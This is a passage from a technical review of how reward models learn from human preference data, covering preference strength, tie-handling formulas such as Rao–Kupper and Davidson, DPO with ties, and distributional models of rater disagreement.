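| Response time | 47.2% |

Ordering by response time did no better than a random order. One likely reason is that the recorded times included the raters' other tasks, such as grading the preference and justifying it. Response time also correlated much more strongly with the length of the text (0.47 for the typical rater) than with agreement among the four raters (−0.08). Grouping by length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05, because raters had slightly weaker preferences between longer texts. The researchers suggest that response time might work on simpler forms where raters only choose.

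The gain from having raters state the strength of their preferences was small enough to be due to chance. Raters chose "slight" more often than "clear", so a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one of a different strength and added nothing to the ranking.

Agreement gave the only clear improvement, 3 percentage points. The method matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs, but it didn't save labour because each pair needed four ratings instead of one. Agreement also doesn't measure how strongly any one person feels. The results do suggest that the order of the agreement scores is safer to learn from than their size, since giving the ordinary model those scores as probability labels improved it by only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

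### What a slight preference means

A developer could treat "slightly better" as an unreliable label and give it little weight, or as a reliable report of a small difference. The participants who judged chatbot answers twice changed their minds more often about slight preferences, which favours giving them little weight, though the numbers were small.

Khorasani and colleagues found better support for the other reading in HelpSteer3, a successor to Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2. They set aside one rater's vote on each pair, kept the cases where the remaining raters all preferred the same answer, and checked whether the set-aside vote agreed. It agreed in 96.4% of the 3,236 cases where the others' preferences were mostly slight, and in all 3,929 cases where they were stronger.

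Perfect agreement in 3,929 judgements of chatbot answers is hard to believe. HelpSteer2 kept only the most similar verdicts for each pair, and similar filtering in HelpSteer3 would produce this pattern. It could keep a lone "slightly better" for the other answer alongside two slight preferences, but not alongside two strong ones. Even so, 96.4% agreement makes it unlikely that most slight preferences in this dataset are guesses. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, that rate would correspond to a large score difference, about 3.3, but the raters were apparently sure of a small difference.

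The researchers point out that their test cannot distinguish a larger true difference from one that is only larger relative to the noise. They prove that grades can distinguish the two only if a prompt has several comparisons whose grades do not add up, as when A beats B by one step, B beats C by one step, and A beats C by only one step. In their HelpSteer3 training data, 12 of the 22,756 prompts meet this condition, and nearly all the others have a single pair of answers.

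They therefore estimated the noise scale from the text of the prompt, pooling information across the whole dataset. They subtracted the margin from the score difference and divided the result by the scale, so that on a noisy prompt the training reacts less sharply to a difference that is too small. A language model trained with the estimated scale beat one trained with a constant scale on 57.7% of 800 prompts, with a reward model as the judge. The estimate seems useful, but the researchers accept that it may reflect errors in the models they used to fit it as much as doubt among the raters. HelpSteer3's grades don't include a separate confidence rating that could show which it reflects.

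## Ties in comparisons and how reward models use them

Grades and confidence ratings assume that the rater prefers one of the two answers. Suppose the five raters compare the kind reply about ibuprofen with the blunt one, on a form that also lets them choose "tie". Odile chooses it because she doesn't care which reply the man gets. Piotr chooses it because one reply has the right tone and the other the right advice, and he feels strongly about both. Ruth chooses it because she doesn't know which advice is right, and Hamid chooses it to get to the next page. Joan has weighed the two replies and thinks they are equally good. A reward model that learns from these five ties will treat them all as judgments that the replies are equally good.

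### What the form lets raters record

Some forms, such as the HelpSteer2 comparison form and Anthropic's early eight-step scale, made raters pick a side. A tie option records that the rater saw no winner, but not why. A few forms split the tie into "both good" and "both bad". Chatbot Arena had a "both are bad" button next to the ordinary tie button, but no "both good" button.

Splitting the tie option into "both good" and "both bad" helps developers see how good two equal replies are, which matters because two dangerous replies need work and two excellent ones don't. It doesn't help a rater who finds each reply good in one way and bad in another, or one who can't judge the replies.

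Even if judges can say whether both answers are good or both are bad, developers can easily lose that information later. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) asked LLM judges which of two answers was more helpful and let them reply "A", "B", "Neither" or "Both". They then counted only clear wins and losses, so the two extra options had no effect on the results. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent the difference between "Neither" and "Both" either, because it depends only on the difference between two scores, which is zero for two equally good answers and for two equally bad ones. A developer could keep the distinction by adding an imaginary, barely acceptable answer with a fixed score of 0, then counting "both good" as two wins over it and "both bad" as two losses.

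### How many ties there are and where they go

People often choose a tie when they can. Kaufmann and colleagues, who developed ResponseRank, report that 26.32% of the judgements in their filtered version of MultiPref were ties. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 29.4% of a set of votes from Chatbot Arena were ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports over a third for the same site, and the two figures probably differ because they come from different sets of votes.

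The share of ties depends heavily on who judges and on what question they answer. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored each answer separately, Guo and colleagues counted a tie whenever two answers had the same overall score, which happened in 17.0% of pairs. Liu and colleagues asked two language models whether the answers in each pair of a public Anthropic dataset were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 rated 847 as equally good (about 0.5%), while Qwen2, given the same question, rated 3,553 that way (about 2.2%), roughly four times as many.

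Developers often discard ties. Kaufmann and colleagues ignored them in both training and testing, which removed roughly 10,000 judgements, though they suggest that ties could indicate a small difference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes similar practices at large companies. For one stage of training Llama 3, Meta kept only pairs in which raters had called one answer "better" or "significantly better". For Qwen2, Alibaba had a reward model pick the best and the worst of several answers, so close pairs never entered the data. The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper objected to ignoring ties as early as 1967, writing that a model without them was "not making full use of the information contained in the no-preference class".

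A dataset may also record a tie as a win for one answer. Guo and colleagues give an example from a version of UltraFeedback in which every pair has a winner. Two answers say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet, and GPT-4 gave both 8.5, but the dataset lists one as the winner. The main visible difference is that the winner ends with the words "Confidence: 95%", so a reward model trained on the pair may learn to favor that phrase.

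### Two formulas for ties

The Bradley–Terry model can be read as describing a rater who perceives the true difference between the scores, d = r_A − r_B, plus some random error, and picks A whenever the perceived difference is above zero. If the error follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact chance of picking A.

Rao and Kupper argued that judges can't detect very small differences, so a judge should declare a tie whenever the perceived difference is smaller than some threshold η. A then wins only if the perceived difference is above η, and B only if it is below −η:

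P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − η)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−d − η)))

The probability of a tie is whatever remains. If one puts 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins) over a common denominator, everything in the numerator cancels except exp(2η) − 1, which leaves

P(tie) = (exp(2η) − 1) · P(A wins) · P(B wins)

When η = 0, there are no ties and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose exp(η) = 2. If the answers have equal scores, each wins with probability 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, and they tie with probability 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3. If A scores 1 point higher, A wins with probability 0.576, B wins with probability 0.155, and they tie with probability 0.269.

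In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson proposed a different formula. He wanted the tie option to leave the odds between the two answers alone, so that A's chance of winning divided by B's would still be exp(d). Rao and Kupper's formula doesn't do this. In the example, A wins 3.7 times as often as B, whereas exp(1) is about 2.7. Davidson wrote the strength of an answer as λ = exp(r) and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

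P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_A λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B))

The constant ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 0.5, equal answers again tie a third of the time, which makes the two formulas easy to compare.

| Score difference | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% |
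| 1 | 57.6% / 26.9% / 15.5% | 50.6% / 30.7% / 18.6% |
| 3 | 90.9% / 6.6% / 2.4% | 78.6% / 17.5% / 3.9% |

Davidson's formula lowers the probability of a tie more slowly as one answer becomes clearly better, so it may suit data in which some raters overlook large differences.

The choice of formula also affects what happens when a developer ignores ties. Suppose Rao and Kupper's formula is right, exp(η) is 2 and the true difference is 1. If raters must choose and those who would have tied pick at random, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model learns a difference of 0.90. If the developer discards the ties instead, it learns 1.31. Liu and colleagues prove that forced choices always shrink the difference, and that higher thresholds shrink it more. With exp(η) = 5, the model would learn only 0.58 from forced choices. Under Davidson's formula, discarding ties wastes data but gives the right difference.

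*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that Chatbot Arena voters called a tie more often when the two models were more evenly matched (a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin). Counting each tie as half a vote for each model reduced the smaller margins, so the researchers call results that leave ties out a best case.

### Training with ties

A reward model can use either formula directly. The loss is still the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability, but there are three possible outcomes. Under Rao and Kupper's formula, the loss for a win is −log σ(d − η), the same as Llama 2's margin loss with one fixed margin for every pair. The loss for a tie is lowest when the scores are equal. With exp(η) = 2, the loss for a tie is 1.10 when the scores differ by 0, 1.31 when they differ by 1, and 2.71 when they differ by 3.

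A simpler method keeps the Bradley–Terry model and gives each tie a soft label of 0.5, as if the rater had been 50% sure that A was better. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal. The methods differ in how strongly a tie pulls the scores together. At a score difference of 1, the slope of the loss is 0.42 for Rao–Kupper with exp(η) = 2, 0.23 for the soft label and 0.16 for Davidson with ν = 0.5.

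Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities as scores:

r = β · log(probability of the answer now / probability under the original model)

The constant β controls how close the model stays to the original. The true score also contains a term that depends only on the prompt and can't be calculated, but subtracting one answer's score from another's cancels it. DPO therefore gives only differences between scores, so comparing both answers with an imaginary one would not work.

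In DPO, two answers have equal scores when training has changed their probabilities by the same factor, even if the model is more likely to write one than the other. If the original model was three times as likely to write the kind reply as the blunt one, a tie between them trains the model to keep that ratio.

### The experiments of 2024

Three teams tested DPO with ties in 2024, each with a different source of ties. Chen and colleagues worked mainly on translation. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, which had to treat one translation in each as the winner, lowered quality at almost every setting. A similar test on summaries of online posts gave the same result.

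The tied pairs did not cause this harm when models were trained with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss. These models reached about the same quality as models trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the original model. The ties therefore helped by restraining training, without making the answers better.

On new pairs, the model trained only on clear pairs, without ties, identified 87.1% of clear preferences but only 33.1% of ties. The Rao–Kupper version identified 74.5% and 71.7%. For tied pairs, the score differences from the model trained without ties had a standard deviation of 13.2, against 1.3 with the Rao–Kupper loss. A difference of 5 already means more than 99% certainty under the Bradley–Terry formula, so the first model often strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations, sometimes the better and sometimes the worse. However, an automatic measure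 determined which pairs were ties, and no person judged them.

Guo and colleagues also used Rao and Kupper's formula, in a method they called TODO, and tested it on human votes from Chatbot Arena and on GPT-4's scores. The table shows how often Mistral-7B, a small language model, predicted the winner in new pairs after training with and without ties.

| | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatbot Arena, no ties | Chatbot Arena, 17% ties |
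|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.5% |

Ties lowered the accuracy of ordinary DPO on both datasets. They helped TODO on the human votes but slightly hurt it on GPT-4's scores. The main UltraFeedback test set had 1,500 pairs, so a gap of one or two points could be due to chance. TODO also beat ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback without any ties, so part of its advantage there came from the fixed margin.

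The share of ties had little effect on general ability. On six standard benchmarks, a Llama 3 model trained with TODO averaged between 70.9% and 71.1% at every share from 0% to 30%, about the same as before any preference training. Mistral's average stayed at about 71% up to a 20% share, then fell to 67.4% at 30%.

Liu and colleagues began with a correction for data that contains no ties. They assumed that some of the recorded winners had been chosen at random, and adjusted the loss to undo the shrinkage this causes. With a very small language model, accuracy on new pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. All their figures would fit a test set of 240 pairs, and with a set that small the gap could be chance. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge, and in 53.7% with Qwen2.

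They then used the ties that Llama 3 and Qwen2 had found in the Anthropic data. The tie-aware model's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the proportion of ties in the training data, and was largest when the data contained only ties. The comparison favors the tie-aware model, because ordinary DPO had to learn from a winner and a loser in every tied pair, so with only ties in the data most of what it learned was noise.

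The teams also disagreed about how often two equal answers should tie. Guo and colleagues' threshold implies a tie rate of 24%, while Chen and colleagues chose 50%. Liu and colleagues set exp(η) to 5 because it gave the best accuracy. That implies a tie rate of 67%, although their own judges had called fewer than 3% of pairs ties. A threshold that high may have helped by acting as a large margin, even if the tie rate it implied was unrealistic.

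### Later uses, and ties that researchers make

By 2026 researchers were using these formulas beyond chatbots. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video with Rao and Kupper's formula, because the ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gave tied videos quite different scores. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) runs a tournament between a model's arguments about moral questions and uses the strengths the formula estimates as rewards for further training. The researchers also pull every strength towards a neutral baseline, because the strength of an argument that never lost could otherwise keep rising.

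*RENEW* (2026) compares the two simplest treatments of ties, discarding them and labelling them 0.5, for models that predict what will happen next in puzzles such as mazes. A program that knew the right answer compared the predictions and declared a tie only when two contained exactly the same amount of error. Even with this strict definition, neither treatment was consistently better, and the differences were small and mostly within the margin of error. On the puzzle game Sokoban, labelling ties 0.5 instead of discarding them reduced the error of a basic method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised that of the researchers' own method from 0.078 to 0.085.

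A more ambitious idea is to create ties on purpose. Preference data often contains spurious features, which predict the rater's choice without making an answer better. For example, if the longer answer usually wins, a model may learn to value length itself. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that more data of the same kind doesn't fix this. It proposes adding pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the spurious feature, so that the model learns to give that feature no value.

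Some of the same researchers refined the method in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026). They label each answer in a tie as the winner half the time, which on average is the same as a soft label of 0.5. A tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally, and its effect grows with the gap between the scores. They therefore train a model on ordinary comparisons, use it to score the answers in a pool of ties, and keep the ties with the largest gaps.

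They tested this on a small Llama model in two tasks. In the first, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated with quality in training but had the opposite correlation in the test. In the second, the safer of two answers was always better, and it usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in the test. To make ties, the researchers swapped the irrelevant details of the winning hotel or deleted the emojis from the safe answer. Accuracy was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis with 500 ties chosen by the size of the gap, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 ties chosen at random.

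These ties work because the researchers know what they changed. A safe answer is just as safe without its emojis, so the model should learn to score the two versions equally. The researchers leave open how to make reliable ties from natural data, where nobody controls which features differ.

### When a tie does not mean equal quality

All of these methods move the two scores closer together when a rater records a tie. That is right for Joan, and mostly right for Odile, since a model loses little by treating answers as equal if she doesn't care which she gets. It is harmful for Ruth. Suppose a safe reply deserves a score 2 points higher than a dangerous one. Half of the raters are pharmacists who vote as Rao and Kupper's formula predicts with exp(η) = 2, and half are people who can't see the danger and always vote for a tie. If the threshold stays the same, the best-fitting difference is 0.69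 instead of 2. Soft labels of 0.5 give 0.76, the same as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would learn if every tie voter had flipped a coin. Giving these raters a tie option is no safer than having them guess. The developer would need to know which ties came from people who couldn't judge, and leave them out.

Piotr's tie misleads the model in a different way. Suppose the kind reply rates 5 for tone and 1 for advice, and the blunt reply rates 1 and 5. A reward model that adds up such qualities can fit his tie by giving tone and advice equal weight, so that both replies total 6. If someone then improves the kind reply's advice to a 2, its total rises to 7, and the model predicts that Piotr prefers it to the blunt reply. He may well be as torn as before, because the advice is still bad.

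Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that two options can be neither better, worse nor exactly equal. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would settle the choice, but sometimes it doesn't. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* defends ties on similar grounds, noting that some options are incomparable and others roughly equivalent, and that a strict order hides this. However, a single tie label also doesn't distinguish incomparable options from roughly equivalent ones.

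Liu and colleagues looked for near-ties in the Anthropic data, meaning pairs whose average score difference across ten reward models was close to zero. Their examples show how different such pairs can be. In one, a person wants to take up running, and both answers ask what kind of running or programme the person has in mind. In another, the question is about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One answer lists several interpretations, while the other talks loosely about poverty and wanting a good life for one's children. Most readers would care which answer they got about the novel, even though the average difference is about zero.

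Errors that raters miss also limit what deliberate ties can do. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post on the LessWrong forum about the first of the two papers on this method, pointed out that nobody can directly observe whether an answer is good. Developers can only make pairs that look equally good after careful checking. The reply was that such ties would make a model rely less on what looks good at a glance, but could not take it beyond what the careful checkers see.

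*Selective Tie Learning* selects the ties with the largest gaps, which would be risky with ties recorded by raters. If researchers constructed the tie, a large gap means that the model rewards something irrelevant. If a rater like Ruth recorded it, the gap may come from a mistake in one response that she missed, and training on her tie would teach the model to ignore that mistake. A developer who wanted to use human ties this way should first have an expert check the pairs with the largest gaps.

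## Disagreement between raters and reward models that represent it

An expert can determine whether one rater's tie reflects a mistake. But when several raters disagree about the same answer, there may be no mistake, and the developer has to decide what the model should learn from their disagreement.

Suppose four raters each give one reply a 3 out of 5, and four raters give another reply 1, 5, 1 and 5. Both replies average 3. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 for one reply and 4 for the other. If a reward model predicts the score r for either reply, its average squared-error loss is

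(r − 3)² + variance

No choice of r changes the variance, so training pushes the scores of both replies towards 3 equally strongly. The model learns the same thing from raters who all found a reply middling as from raters of whom some loved it and others hated it. Developers often discard disagreement in comparisons too, by recording only the majority's choice. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vote of 3 to 2 then affects training exactly as a vote of 5 to 0 does.

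### How often raters disagree, and over what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted disagreements in two datasets that record every rater's judgement. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers and could call a preference slight or significant, or choose a tie. In HelpSteer2, raters scored each answer on its own, so the researchers treated a difference of 1 between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They counted raters as divided on a pair if they preferred different answers and at least one had a significant preference. This happened in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences in both directions in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

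These shares alone don't show that people want different things. Suppose every pair had a clearly better answer and each rater picked the wrong one by accident one time in ten. Four raters would all choose correctly on only about 66% of pairs and would disagree on nearly all the others.

Comparing how often raters disagree on different questions helps show whether carelessness explains their disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that raters took opposite sides on 46% of MultiPref pairs when asked which answer was better overall, but all gave the same judgement of harmlessness on 87%. Careless raters would make mistakes on both questions, although harmlessness is easy to judge when neither answer is harmful. In HelpSteer2, 24% of answers had both low and high scores for helpfulness.

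Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the shares for each cause add up to more than 100%.

| How the answers differ | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of a vague prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command line | 20% | 22% |
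| Length | Advice on a gold or silver necklace in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot, described in a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, explained at two levels of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
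| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a sum with garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | A hostile question about Latinos, corrected gently or firmly | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A technical question about number theory | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites the study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the cases, but the table can't support that figure. The table's last row counts mistakes in the AI's answers, which some raters may have missed or forgiven. It has no row for raters who misread the question or clicked the wrong button, because the researchers worked from the answers and did not ask the raters for their reasons.

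Nearly any two answers differ in length or format, so a tired rater's random choice could easily be mistaken for a difference in taste. Counting the same differences in pairs on which raters agreed would show how much they contribute to disagreement. The causes of disagreement were also hard to judge. When three of the researchers labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate (0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Still, more care probably wouldn't bring people to agree on which nonsense poem about beans is better.

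### What standard reward models learn from a split vote

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and measured how strongly they favoured one answer in 500 new pairs. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and 66% when most raters had called a tie. Ideally its predictions would also be closer to 50% when raters disagreed, but the researchers report that they were much like those for pairs on which raters agreed.

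A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's average scores did slightly better. The gap between its two predicted scores was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 where they agreed on a tie, and 1.22 where they were divided, about halfway between the other two. But the gap rose to 1.34 on pairs where raters had significant preferences in opposite directions, which is where a small gap would have been most useful.

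Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's did not solve the problem. It made the MultiPref model less confident about everything. The probability it gave its preferred response fell from 79% to 67% when raters agreed on a preference, and from 66% to 58% when they agreed on a tie. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can only represent a split vote as a smaller score difference. If three out of four raters choose A, the best-fitting difference is 1.10, whether the raters care deeply or hardly at all.

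### Majority labels and full votes pick different winners

Training on majority labels instead of all labels can also change which answer ranks highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on all labels, with unlimited data, ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that a model trained on majority labels instead follows the Copeland rule, ranking answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

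Suppose 100 raters see three replies to the man with the sore back. Fifty-five rank the blunt reply first, a cautious one second and a rambling one last. The other 45 detest the blunt reply, so they rank the cautious one first, the rambling one second and the blunt one last.

| | Head-to-head contests won | Average share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2 | 55% |
| Cautious | 1 | 72.5% |
| Rambling | 0 | 22.5% |

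A developer who records only majorities will train the model to prefer the blunt reply, which 45 raters put last, while one who keeps every vote will train it to prefer the cautious reply, which nobody put last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours answers that most people can accept, and that critics accuse it of favouring bland ones. The Borda ranking also depends on which answers are in the pool. If the pool had nine near-copies of the cautious reply, and raters had no preference among them, each copy's average share would fall to 54.5% and the blunt reply would come first again.

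Neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly need the information. Suppose three in four users rate an answer with the information 3 and one without it 4, while the rest rate them 5 and 1. The answer with the information has the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3.25, but three in four users would choose the other answer in a comparison. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from comparisons, however many there are. Averaging ratings hides disagreement between raters, but it lets strong feelings count for more.

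### LLM judges on divided pairs

Many developers use LLM judges to evaluate models. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a judge calls a tie when people are divided, and the table shows how often it picked a winner instead.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Raters agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters were divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
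| Raters had significant preferences both ways | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about divided pairs as about agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive about divided pairs overall, but not about the most divided ones. The judge can be right to name a winner, since a divided panel can still have a majority. The larger problem is that it kept favouring the same kinds of answer. When raters were divided over whether to comply with a provocative request, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both answers refused, one that plainly said it could not help lost 71% of the time, and one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77%.

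The judge gave answers to vague prompts an average of 8.48 out of 10 when they covered several interpretations and 6.94 when they asked what the user meant. It would therefore probably mark down a model that asked the man with the sore back about his dose and his kidneys.

The researchers then looked for divided pairs in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge. They trained a reward model to predict how raters would spread their scores from 1 to 5, and multiplied the probabilities of a 1 and a 5 to estimate how divisive each answer was. They judged that 21 of the 50 most divisive prompts had one answer that complied and one that refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six cases a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other answer in five of them.

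Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop the judge from penalising a reasonable policy, but the benchmark would no longer test how models handle requests that divide people. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes an alternative: training the LLM judge to predict the share of people who would prefer each answer.

### Reward models that predict a spread

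The same study introduces a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores instead of a single number. It works as follows.

1. For each answer, the model predicts a mean score μ and a variance σ². The mean represents the typical rater's view, and the variance represents how widely raters differ.
2. It treats a rater's score as a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and variance. The difference between a rater's scores for two answers then follows a bell curve too, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ is higher when more raters called the pair a tie, because people tend to score similar answers alike. The researchers use it only in training.
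3. Two cut-offs turn the difference into a label. Between −0.5 and 0.5 it is a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference for A, and above 1.5 a significant preference for A. The negative side works the same way for B.
4. The area under the curve in each region gives the probability of each of the five labels. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities match the shares of raters who gave each label.

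Suppose that in each of two pairs, both answers have the same mean score, so the average difference is zero. The standard deviation of the difference (the square root of its variance) is 1 in one pair and 3 in the other.

| Standard deviation | Tie | Slight preference either way | Significant preference either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

A single-score model would treat these pairs identically. If all four raters call a tie, the training loss (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match) is 0.96 with the narrow curve and 2.02 with the wide one. If two raters significantly prefer A and two significantly prefer B, the loss is 2.01 with the narrow curve and 0.48 with the wide one. So training on ties narrows the curve, and training on strong disagreement widens it.

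However, a wide spread does not explain why raters differ. Four raters like Hamid could also produce a wide spread, while four like Piotr would all enter 3 and produce no spread.

### How well the spread detects disagreement

To detect divided pairs, Zhang and colleagues looked for a small gap between the two means and large standard deviations. For ordinary models, they looked for a small gap between the two scores. They evaluated each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one (0.5 for guessing).

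| Reward model | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mean and variance, earlier version | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, new version | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Five-way classifier | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The new model predicts raters' preferences as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model and detects disagreement better. But a score of 0.615 means that, given one pair of responses that strongly divides raters and one that doesn't, it ranks them in the wrong order nearly four times in ten. If 11% of pairs were strongly divisive and the detector's scores followed bell curves, only about 19% of the pairs with the top 11% of scores would be strongly divisive. That is too unreliable for deciding which pairs to remove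 from training, though it might help a developer choose which pairs to show to more raters.

The comparison with ordinary models also overstates the new model's advantage. When a small score gap was taken as the sign of disagreement, Nemotron, a large existing model, scored 0.400, which means that its gaps tended to be larger on divided pairs. Taking a large gap as the sign instead would have scored 0.600, almost as good as the new model. Perhaps people are most divided over pairs of very different answers, and reward models also give those answers very different scores.

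Other work also finds disagreement hard to predict. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual variance in ratings across three datasets. Models trained to predict the whole distribution of ratings detected which items raters would disagree on about as well as models trained to predict the variance directly.

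### The earlier version and a missing unit

The earlier mean-and-variance model in the table comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues. It ignores ties and the strength of preferences, and uses only the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. They wanted to detect what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity.

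They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in some pairs and the more harmless one in others, without telling the model which question the raters had answered. They then measured how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model did so in 25.1% of cases and the mean-and-variance model in 30.5%. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its curve lowered the mean-and-variance model's rate to 20.3%, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. The same change lowered the rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy, in a version that spreads probability over fixed score levels instead of a bell curve.

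Fang and colleagues point out that the size of this spread, like the noise scale described earlier, cannot be determined from plain choices, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the probability unchanged. In their experiments, the spread predicted by such a model was strongly correlated with the mean, so it added little. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 fix the unit of measurement, which may be one reason their version works better.

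Fang and colleagues fix the unit of the reward scale with two extra labels on single answers, which record whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. These labels make it possible to estimate the mean and the spread separately. With the thresholds set at 2 and 4, if 84% of raters find an answer acceptable and 16% find it good, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is 2.

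With these labels, a small reward model trained on MultiPref scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% without them. But the labels came from another reward model and LLM judges, not people. Those systems are strong judges, so some of the improvement may come from copying them. On a second benchmark of human preferences, the MultiPref model did no better than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

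### Two camps under one bell curve

A bell curve fitted to the ratings 1, 5, 1 and 5 peaks at 3, a score nobody gave. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues borrowed a method from image generators. Their diffusion reward model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form separate groups.

On HelpSteer2, the model's helpfulness scores split into separate groups for 63.2% of answers that received both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of answers whose ratings were at most one point apart. The model evidently learned something about where raters disagree. It averaged 66.2% on five benchmarks, and an earlier model with a simple bell curve averaged 66.1%, so representing opposing groups of raters did not help it pick the better answer.

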